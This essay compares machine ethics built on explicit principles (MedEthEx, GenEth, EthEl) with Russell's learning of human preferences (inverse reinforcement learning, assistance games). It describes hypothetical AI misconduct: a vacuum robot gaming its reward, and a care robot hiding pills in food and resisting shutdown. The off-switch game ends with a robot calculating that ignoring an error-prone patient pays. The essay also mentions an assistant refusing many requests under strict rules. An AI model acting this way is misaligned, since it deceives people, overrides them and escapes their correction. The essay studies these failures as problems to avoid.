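# Learning human preferences from behavior versus building ethical principles into machines

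## The problem and the two proposed answers

Machine ethics is the project of making a machine's own behavior ethically acceptable by giving it some capacity for moral decision. It took shape after 2000, when philosophers and a few computer scientists began to ask how software and robots should act when nobody approves each step. Its best-known programs work from explicit moral principles. A rival proposal came later from AI research. Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that the machine infer people's preferences from their behavior and stay uncertain about what those preferences are. Russell uses "preference" to mean a person's ranking of possible futures, which covers everything the person cares about, not only moral matters.

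In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, described a robot that brings pills four times a day to an old woman who lives alone. One morning she refuses them. Wallach preferred this case to speculation about superintelligence because machines would face it soon. They have begun to face it, and *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) reports that the companion robot ElliQ already keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

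Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built programs for this kind of refusal. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article for Scientific American, describes a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. The robot weighs prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in a given case. Susan Anderson told UConn Today that the duties are to let the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect her autonomy. The balance among these duties determines whether the robot reminds her again, leaves her alone or informs a caregiver. It should readily accept her refusal of a vitamin, but if she keeps refusing a heart drug, it should eventually contact the doctor.

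Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, came to the problem by asking what would happen if his field succeeded. He proposes that the robot's only aim should be to satisfy the woman's preferences, which it does not know at the start and learns about mainly from her behavior. Her refusal is therefore evidence about her preferences. She may hate the nausea the drug causes, want one morning without interruptions, or have mixed up the days, and each explanation calls for a different response. The robot treats several of these explanations as possible, and it watches or asks before it does anything drastic.

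### Rewards, policies and Markov decision processes

AI researchers usually describe such a choice as a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For the care robot, a state might record the hour, the time since the last dose and the number of reminders so far. The state has to include the time since the last dose because the model has no other memory. The actions are to remind, to wait and to call the nurse. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each state that could follow. A policy specifies what the robot does in each state. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, and the best policy is the one that yields the most reward on average over time.

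Changing only the reward function can change the robot's policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a swallowed dose is worth 10, a reminder carries a penalty of 2 for annoyance, and a nurse's visit carries a penalty of 6 for lost privacy. Another reminder works three times in ten, and the nurse succeeds eight times in ten. Looking one step ahead, a reminder is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, a call to the nurse is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2, and waiting is worth 0, so the robot calls the nurse. If the patient minds the visit more and its penalty rises to 9, the value of the call drops to −1, and the robot reminds her instead.

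Programmers can calculate a policy once they have a reward function. The dispute is about where that function should come from and whether a machine should use one at all. A robot that follows explicit duties can rank its options by rules instead.

### Wallach and Allen's map of the field

*Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, by Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, gave machine ethics its vocabulary. Oxford University Press published it in late 2008, though it is often dated 2009. The book's concern is practical, as it was in *Why Machine Ethics?*, where Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set aside whether machines can be genuine moral agents and asked only how to get them to act as if they were. They described how Allen drove from Texas to California without using his credit card. When he tried it at a petrol pump near the Pacific, it was refused because the company's computer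 had flagged a purchase nearly 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. A phone call fixed the problem, but an equally blind decision about a life-saving operation would be far more serious.

Wallach and Allen placed machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. A machine has operational morality when its designers have made the moral choices in advance. That works in closed settings with few options. For example, a pill dispenser that beeps at nine and locks at ten is morally sound because its designers planned for the risk of a double dose. A machine has functional morality when it can, to some degree, detect for itself what matters ethically in a situation and choose accordingly. The care robot needs this, since no designer can list every reason a patient might have for saying no. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, added that he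 and Wallach did not intend these distinctions to be strict, and that functional morality may fall well short of full human moral agency.

Engineers could build functional morality through a top-down approach, a bottom-up approach or a hybrid of the two. In a top-down approach, they first choose an ethical theory or a set of principles to govern how the machine evaluates actions. This might be utilitarianism (do whatever produces the most good overall), Kant's categorical imperative (act only on rules that everyone could follow) or the Ten Commandments. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its standards through learning, development or simulated evolution. Wallach, Franklin and Allen explain in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that a bottom-up design may use a theory to specify the task, but not as the machine's control structure.

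### Why principles alone may fail

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are the usual example of a top-down design and its problems. In his stories of the 1940s, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm; it must obey people, unless that would break the rule about harm; and it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other rules. If the care robot followed these laws, it could not use the law of obedience to choose between a patient who orders it to take the pills away and a doctor who orders it to stay until she swallows them. It would have to fall back on the law against harm. Since a missed dose does some harm, and preventing harm outranks obedience, the robot would have to override the patient every time, however slight the harm and however good her reasons.

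Asimov based decades of stories on such conflicts. Wallach (2007) recounts in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that Asimov added a law about harm to humanity as a whole in 1985, but it removed none of the dilemmas. Roger Clarke, who examined the stories from an engineer's perspective, suggested that an engineer might well give up on rules as a way to build moral robots.

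A theory with a single principle, such as utilitarianism, avoids conflicts between rules, but it requires computing consequences. A utilitarian robot would have to work out how today's missed pill affects the patient's health, how nagging affects her trust in the robot, how lost trust affects whether she takes next month's doses, and so on. Allen and colleagues argued that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so no computer could calculate them all. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out utilitarianism for people, who cannot complete the calculation either. Allen and colleagues recognized this and asked how a theory that no program can implement could be a sufficient guide for people. A machine could also look ahead only so far and work with estimates, as chess programs do.

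Missing knowledge looks like the more serious obstacle. To apply almost any theory, a machine needs considerable knowledge of human psychology and the effects of its actions, and a way to tell whether it has enough information. Wallach and colleagues treated this as a version of the frame problem, roughly the problem of finding the facts relevant to a decision without checking every fact. Language models have since given programs access to much everyday knowledge, so the obstacle is less serious than it was in 2010. It remains for the care robot, which needs information about its particular patient.

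There is also no agreed moral theory to build into a machine. Wallach noted that some three thousand years of moral philosophy had not produced one, and concluded that a machine built on any single theory would not be acceptable to everyone. He allowed that a narrow domain may have its own framework, such as a short list of duties in medicine or a weighing of costs and benefits in finance, but the problem grows when one machine works in several domains. Allen thought the disagreement was easy to exaggerate, since a Kantian and a utilitarian, or a Christian and a Buddhist, agree about most ordinary wrongs.

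A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputed these doubts, arguing that Wallach and Allen had tested top-down design against grand philosophical theories, when an engineer would start with something smaller. Its example was a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who started with judgments that people from very different populations share about trolley cases, in which saving several people from a runaway trolley costs one life. They found that these judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which in its usual form permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it, and they wrote that doctrine in a logic programming language. The program can also give reasons for its choices that a person can follow. The example does show that a modest principle can run on a computer, but only for a small family of cases that philosophers described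 in advance.

### Why learning alone may fail

Wallach and Allen were no less critical of bottom-up designs. Wallach observed that evolution and learning are slow, even in a computer where a generation passes in seconds. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach judged the learning algorithms of the day far from matching even very young children. That objection is weaker now, because modern systems learn a great deal from enormous bodies of text.

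His other objection, about the goal, has held up better. Evolution requires a test of fitness, as learning requires a standard of success, and nobody knows how to write down either one for morality. In a lecture, Wallach (2007) wondered what the survival of the "most moral" could mean in a simulation. Allen and colleagues added that upbringing, the one process known to produce moral adults, does not do so very reliably. Allen also noted that when a complex learned system does something odd, it is often unclear why.

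In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a language model trained on human moral verdicts, and let the public type in situations. In the Carnegie Council podcast episode *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen described how Delphi labeled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if the user added that it would save enough people. Delphi had learned patterns in the wording of verdicts, which was not quite what it was meant to learn. One program's failures don't discredit the whole approach, and later models handle such sentences far better. But more data and computing power do not by themselves settle what a model should learn from the data.

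### The hybrid, and a common misreading

*Moral Machines* is skeptical of writing moral rules into robots by hand, though people who know it mainly by its title often think it argues for doing so. Wallach and Allen called top-down theorizing "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" and doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. The book has a chapter on each approach, followed by one on merging them. On the podcast, Allen complained that Delphi's makers had rejected top-down design and never considered the hybrid, which he had been recommending since a 2000 paper with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser.

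In Allen's sketch of a hybrid, training gives the machine quick and generally sound reactions. He argued that no rule such as "never borrow a tool without asking" could replace them, because sometimes one should borrow the tool without asking. A slower process then checks the results against principles and, where something went wrong, retrains the reactions or revises the principles. For example, the care robot might learn to remind its patient cheerfully every ten minutes to take her pills, until she starts hiding from it. She takes more pills, but a review based on her autonomy would still count the reminders as a failure. Allen admitted that this self-correction is a very hard problem and perhaps the point where the project becomes science fiction.

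Wallach and Allen also thought that, besides reasoning and training, a moral machine would need what they called supra-rational faculties, including some understanding of emotions and of people's beliefs and intentions. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether someone is refusing out of fear or irritation will handle both cases badly, whatever its principles.

### Three questions that separate the proposals

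The Andersons' later programs learn their explicit principles from examples, and Russell's machine learns from behavior but pursues an aim its designers fixed beforehand. Both designs are therefore partly top-down and partly bottom-up, so it is more useful to compare them by what the machine learns from, what it stores, and what it does when it is uncertain.

The Andersons' programs learn from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, using duties drawn from moral theory. Russell's machine learns from the behavior of the people it serves. Unlike a verdict about what ought to happen, behavior is only a fact about what somebody did, and Wallach recalled David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is". But the ethicists have never met the woman with the pills, while Russell's machine would learn from her own behavior.

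The Andersons' robot stores a principle that a person can read, dispute and correct. Allen considered this a strength of top-down designs in general, because their commitments are explicit and the machine can cite them to explain its actions. Russell's machine stores probabilities over reward functions. In the earlier example, it might assign equal probability to the nurse's visit being worth −6 or −9 to the patient.

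Both robots may contact a person, but for different reasons. The Andersons' robot informs a caregiver when the balance of duties favors doing so, even if it is certain of its principle. Allen and colleagues left open whether a machine should hand over to people whenever all its options might do harm, and whether it would then still be autonomous enough to be useful. For Russell's machine, doubt about what the patient wants is a reason to ask her. If a visit is equally likely to bother her by 6 or by 9, calling the nurse is worth 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 on average and a reminder is worth 1, so a robot that had to act at once would remind her. If it can first ask how she would feel about a visit, and she answers truthfully, it will call the nurse if the answer is 6 and gain 2, or remind her if the answer is 9 and gain 1, for an average of 1.5. The question is worth asking as long as it bothers her by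 less than 0.5. A robot that was already certain of either number would gain nothing by asking.

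## Giving machines explicit ethical principles

If the care robot calls the nurse over its patient's objection, it can cite both its principle and the cases from which a program derived that principle. The Andersons consider this one of the main benefits of explicit principles. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) compares guidance by principle with the usual practice of blocking bad behavior item by item, which often rules out harmless behavior too. A single principle is easier to audit and extend. It can also lead a robot to fetch help for somebody in distress, whereas a list of prohibitions could only keep the robot from doing harm itself.

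The Andersons want ethicists to settle the principle by agreeing on cases. They expect more agreement here than in ethics generally, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. That is plausible for a care robot, which has little to weigh against its patient's interests except its need to recharge.

They also doubt that people's conduct is a good model for machines. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) appeared after deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had come to dominate AI. In it, Susan Anderson objected to reproducing human values as they stand: "We are not ideal beings!" Michael Anderson said that deep learning turns unvetted data into black boxes, and he found it hard to see how anyone could guarantee that such systems would behave ethically.

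### Ross's duties and Rawls's method

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, was based on utilitarianism rather than duties. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it worked. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. Jeremy multiplied the two figures for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The program was simple to write, but its makers gave up the theory behind it because maximizing total pleasure can justify killing one person to save five.

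Some researchers turned to the prima facie duties that W. D. Ross set out in 1930. His seven duties are to keep promises, make amends, return favors, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Under this list, consequences matter but are not all that matters, and a programmer can add or drop duties to suit a field.

But Ross offered no rule for resolving conflicts between duties. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), imagined someone who is about to clean their elderly parents' gutters, as promised, when a friend whose car has broken down calls and mentions an old favor. Ross would have this person consult intuition. A machine has no intuition to consult, and people's intuition tends to favor the more convenient duty.

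The Andersons borrowed John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts judgments about particular cases and general principles until they are consistent with each other. In their version, ethicists supply verdicts on cases where they agree, a program generalizes a principle from those verdicts, and the principle is tested on further cases. The verdicts mostly stay fixed while the principle changes to fit them.

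### The antibiotic case

MedEthEx, short for "medical ethics expert", advises only on whether a doctor should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It weighs the care robot's three duties, which medical ethicists call respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not causing or allowing harm) and beneficence (doing good). It scores each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

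A patient whose religion forbids medicines might refuse an antibiotic, knowing that he risks complications that are unlikely to be severe. Medical ethicists would accept his refusal, because he understands what he is doing and the decision is his own. Accepting it scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for non-maleficence and −1 for beneficence, while trying again to persuade him scores −1, +1 and +1. Simply adding the scores would therefore favor trying again, by 1 to 0.

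Giving the duties different weights does not solve the problem. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *h* the weight of non-maleficence, and suppose no benefit is at stake. The doctor must accept a fully autonomous refusal even if it risks severe harm. Accepting scores 3 points higher than trying again on autonomy and 4 points lower on non-maleficence, so 3*a* must be greater than 4*h*. If the refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm, the doctor should try again. Trying again scores 2 points lower than accepting on autonomy and 2 points higher on non-maleficence, so *h* must be greater than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

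The Andersons therefore used inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. They trained MedEthEx on four cases, with the scores again in the order autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, for religious reasons | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
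| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the false belief that he has no cancer | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably out of depression | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

The program learned from these that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. This principle gave the right answer for the other 14 of the 18 possible types of case, including the milder antibiotic case.

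This result is less impressive than it sounds. The 18 types combine two degrees of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. The refusal is fully autonomous in nine of them, and one clause decides all nine in the patient's favor. The other nine need three more clauses. Each training case produced exactly one clause, so the four examples were very well chosen. Four fully autonomous refusals would have contained no information about when to try again. The verdicts on the other 14 types came from the same sources as the first four, a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist.

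Anderson and Anderson believed that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. But the form of the rule depends on the scoring scale. If a fully autonomous refusal had scored +10 instead of +2, ordinary weights would have fitted all 18 types.

### How GenEth learns a rule

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and its scale. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presented a program that develops both in conversation with an ethicist. The paper's main example was a car that can take control from its driver.

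In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist picks out three relevant features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist judges leaving the driver alone to be the better action. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives a differential of (0, 0, 2). It then swaps the actions to make a negative case, (0, 0, −2), which the finished rule must reject.

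A rule in GenEth consists of lower bounds on these differentials. The program starts with the loosest bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which admit every case, and raises them until the negative case no longer passes. Here it only has to raise the bound on autonomy to −1. Under this first rule, an action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse for the driver's autonomy.

In the second case, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), and this time the ethicist would take control. The differential is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The first rule gets both wrong, so GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2). When it raises the bounds on lane-keeping and autonomy to −1, it shuts out both negative cases, but it also loses the new positive case, whose autonomy differential is −2. GenEth keeps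 these bounds as one part of the rule and starts a second part to recover the lost case. In the second part it raises only the bound on lane-keeping, to 1, which admits (0, 2, −2) and neither negative case. One action is now preferable to another if either of these conditions holds:

- it is no more than 1 point worse at staying in lane and no more than 1 point worse for the driver's autonomy;
- it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.

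Neither part has a condition on collisions, because collisions did not affect which action was right in either of the two cases. If two actions were identical except that one caused a crash, the rule would rank them equally. A later case, with a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind, corrects this by adding a part about collisions.

The ethicist supplies the features, the scores and the verdicts. GenEth works out whether each feature is something to maximize or minimize, what the thresholds are and how they combine. It also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the cases differ in a way the scores don't capture, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen the scale. Detecting contradictions may be the program's most useful function, since it forces people to say what they think the difference is.

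After six cases, the rule has five parts and fits every example, but it can still produce contradictory results. One part favors whichever action keeps the car in its lane, without any condition about harm, and another favors whichever action better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, and taking control would keep the car in the lane and hit the child. Under this rule, each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases cannot cover driving and expected more cases to refine the rule, but someone would have to think of a case like this one before it could be used to fix the contradiction.

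### The eldercare robot

EthEl, an eldercare system, was the Andersons' first machine to control its own actions. It uses the MedEthEx principle, but notifies an overseer where the doctor would try again. They ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to Anderson and Anderson, the overseer enters the time for a medicine, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest good it could do, and how many hours each would take to occur. As the hours pass, the scores shift, until reminding the patient or notifying the overseer becomes the preferable action.

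Nothing on that list concerns the patient's reasons, although the MedEthEx principle depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The robot could not distinguish a patient who refuses because of her faith from one who has mixed up the days.

In the later version, described in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), the robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding, engaging with a patient, warning, notifying and looking for a task. It scores each one against seven duties and uses its principle to rank the actions. In one worked example, reminding scores +1 on honoring commitments and every other action scores −1. The principle ranks reminding first, even though reminding scores −1 on keeping the robot ready and charging scores +1. Warning the patient scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying scores −2. *A Value-Driven Eldercare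 Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the design in simulation and on a physical robot.

### The Ethical Turing Test

A working robot shows that a principle can govern behavior, but not that the principle is any good. To check that, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In their Ethical Turing Test, a program passes if its choices match an ethicist's often enough. They put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, reconsidering a treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 agreed with the program, or 88%. (The paper speaks of 28 questions in each of the four domains, but that would have produced 560 answers.)

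One of the five ethicists belonged to the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. Since the program reproduces its training verdicts by design, those questions test only whether outside ethicists share the project's judgments. The other 11 questions, which span four domains, also test whether the learned principles carry over to new cases.

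No more than two of the five ethicists sided against the program in any of the 28 dilemmas. This is some evidence of the consensus that the Andersons rely on, though five is a small sample. The most disputed domain was reconsidering a treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx addressed. The Andersons replied that nobody is likely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine. But they had started with medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields.

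### Hooker and Kim's criticism

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University share the Andersons' preference for principles but would not derive them from anyone's intuitions. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), they pointed to experiments in which morally irrelevant details sway people's moral judgments, and they doubted that ethicists do much better. Their evidence on ethicists is indirect, as they acknowledged, because the review they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and did not test their intuitions.

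They proposed to start from the reasons for an action. Anyone who acts for a reason has in effect adopted a rule, "if these reasons apply, do this", and a programmer can write such a rule into a machine. The rule must then pass three tests:

- The reasons must still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Lying whenever it is convenient fails, because nobody would believe the lies.
- The action must not interfere with what other people have coherent plans to do, unless they have given informed consent.
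- Among the actions that pass the first two tests, it must produce at least as much expected good as any other.

The tests lead to a different verdict for the care robot. Hooker and Kim considered a patient who puts off a medicine that would only make her more comfortable. The Andersons concluded that the robot should not notify the supervisor, because doing so would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagreed, since a call does not stop her from doing anything. She may not want the supervisor to know, but they held that this preference is not a plan of action. If the call would make her lose privileges that she means to use, the robot may still make it, provided she consented to such calls beforehand and had a real alternative.

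This exposes a weakness in the Andersons' method. Their programs use scores for autonomy but don't define it, so when two people disagree about whether a phone call violates it, the program can only record whichever score it receives. Hooker and Kim do define autonomy, but narrowly. Their second test alone would allow a robot to report anything about a patient to anyone, as long as the report blocked none of her plans. They also left "interference" undefined and relied on the programmer to describe each plan correctly, so their method still depends on human judgment.

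Another of their objections is mistaken because MedEthEx compares scores with thresholds instead of adding them up. They imagined a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 stockholders, and argued that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits. But the program's first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however large the opposing scores are, and a similar clause could protect the manager.

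### Acting where ethicists disagree

The Andersons' method cannot learn from cases on which ethicists disagree. The Andersons answered that well-publicized disputes, such as the one over abortion, obscure how much is settled, including that slavery is wrong. They added that scoring a disputed case may at least show whether people disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much each should count. They would keep machines out of cases that remain disputed, even if that means giving up some uses that people would like.

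This can work in a care home, because a nurse can take over the disputed cases. Hooker and Kim objected that a machine may be unable to stay out of such cases, since not choosing is itself a choice. For example, a car that leaves the driver in control as a pedestrian comes closer has made a decision about the pedestrian.

This approach is even harder to apply to a general-purpose system. GenEth needs a known type of dilemma, two possible actions, a score for every relevant feature and a set of agreed verdicts. In one morning, a general assistant might get questions from a man who wants to report his brother for tax fraud and a woman who is unsure whether to tell her mother a diagnosis. Nobody can prepare scored cases for everything people will bring to it. If the assistant kept strictly to the Andersons' rule, it would have to refuse to help many of these people, which would leave some of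 them worse off.

It could instead fall back on giving advice. Anderson and colleagues thought that machine ethics should begin with advisers like MedEthEx, partly because an adviser can pass a difficult decision back to its user. An assistant could lay out the considerations for the woman and leave the choice to her, and ethicists might well agree that this is acceptable even if they disagree about what she should do. A system can't do this when it acts for somebody it can't reach. Michael Anderson suggested in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* that when duties are very closely matched and time runs out, the machine can pick one. It would then be acting without the consensus among ethicists that was supposed to justify its actions.

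## Russell's case for learning what people prefer

When ethicists disagree about a case, the Andersons' robot has no agreed principle to follow. Russell's proposal doesn't depend on such agreement, because he was addressing a different problem. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He argues that this approach becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly.

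A slightly wrong objective is only a nuisance in a weak machine, but it could do more harm in a capable one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a vacuum robot from Russell and Norvig's textbook that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, until its owner changes the program. A clever enough care robot that earned reward for every dose its patient swallowed might hide the pills in her soup, since its reward would not include her trust or her right to refuse. It would also have a reason to stop her from switching it off, because it could not deliver pills while off.

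The programmers could add a penalty for hiding pills, but that would not prevent the tricks they had not thought of. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell thinks nobody can put every goal, exception and caveat into a reward function with the correct weights, or even know what the right ones are. This would lead to catastrophe only if people also could not correct the machine once they noticed the mistake. That is unlikely with a pill robot but more plausible with a machine that acts faster than people can follow and can foresee their attempts to stop it.

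Russell would replace the standard model with three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- At the start, it does not know for certain what people prefer.
- Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from their behavior.

The objective of satisfying people's preferences makes Asimov's law of self-preservation unnecessary, since a robot that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order. It also doesn't require the robot to do everything for them. Russell points out that people don't want to lose their own abilities, so a machine might sometimes refuse to tie somebody's shoelaces. He expects most of the safety to come from the machine's uncertainty about what people prefer. The behavior it learns from includes what people say and the choices they describe in books.

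### Russell's objections to machine ethics

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema magazine, had written that no single set of values suits all peoples, which makes it hard to say what AI should align with. Russell replied by pointing him to a passage of *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. In it, Russell calls "putting in values" the mistake he wants people to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He prefers to speak of preferences, which cover how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". A machine could keep a separate model of preferences for each person on Earth and treat all its predictions as uncertain.

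This objection has some force against the Andersons. Their programs can revise a principle during training, but a deployed robot treats it as settled. The robot would not change the weight it gives a patient's autonomy, however often she objected. Russell's machine could learn from her objections that it had misjudged her preferences. But its overall aim of satisfying preferences is also fixed, and if that aim is wrong, evidence about preferences will not correct it.

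Russell also thinks that machine ethics concentrates on the wrong cases. He argues that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without endangering humanity, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This is a reasonable argument about priorities for anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe. It gives less reason to neglect ethics in a care home, where a robot that overrode a patient's wishes every morning would wrong her without threatening anyone else.

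### Inferring preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from people's behavior the reward function they seem to be pursuing. Programmers normally do the reverse, starting with a reward function and calculating the best policy. In the Bayesian version of IRL, the program starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates the probabilities after every choice it observes.

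The robot in the earlier example, which gives equal probability to a nurse's visit bothering its patient by 6 or by 9, could learn more by letting her choose between the nurse and another reminder. As before, the nurse is worth 2 to her if a visit bothers her by 6 and −1 if it bothers her by 9, while the reminder is worth 1 either way. IRL programs often model people as usually picking the better option but sometimes slipping, with the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this model, she would pick the reminder 27% of the time if a visit bothers her by 6 and 88% of the time if it bothers her by 9. If she does pick it, the probability that a visit bothers her by 9 rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. If she picks it again the next day, the probability reaches 91%.

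The result depends on how rational the program assumes she is. A program that assumed she never makes mistakes would treat one choice as conclusive, even if she had pressed the wrong button, while one that assumed she chooses at random would learn nothing from her choices. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot served people best when it assumed something between these extremes.

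### Assistance games

A robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this easy to ensure by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward, instead of having it adopt her reward function as its own. They were more concerned that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not show a watching robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

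They therefore described the situation as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the person's and the robot's actions, and *θ* stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to the possible values of *θ* and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. Because they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, although nobody has programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

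In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at *θ* = 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumed she was ignoring it would infer from two staples only that *θ* is below 0.5, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

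They also ran simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, in which a demonstrator moved around a map while a robot watched. A demonstrator designed to be informative taught the robot more than one designed only to collect as much reward as it could. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people teach.

If a robot ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it, she may even be unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrated this with building blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Two blocks are already in place, and the person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. Shape B needs a block at the side next. A person who wants B will always place the side block, while a person working alone on A will place it half the time. Seeing a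 side block therefore only doubles the odds of B. If the robot started out 25% sure of B, it is now 40% sure, so it adds the top block and completes A. If the person places the top block herself, the robot adds the side block and still completes A.

A robot that expects to be taught interprets the same move differently. Someone who wanted A and knew that the robot was watching would place the top block, because that move is unambiguous. A person who places the side block must therefore want B, and the robot can help after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this works for a class of games in which one move can signal each goal. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that it still responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome.

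### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues used another small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the care robot is deciding whether to phone its patient's daughter about the missed pills. It estimates a 70% chance that the call would be worth +10 to the patient and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. It can make the call, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the patient switch it off if she objects.

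Calling at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the patient always allows a good call and always stops a bad one, deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The extra 3 points come from the bad calls she prevents. The robot lets her keep the switch because it learns about her preferences from her decision, so it needs no separate rule about obedience.

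People make mistakes, though. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the call is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.7(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3*e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*. This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. A patient who often confuses the days might have a higher error rate, and the robot would then calculate that ignoring her is better.

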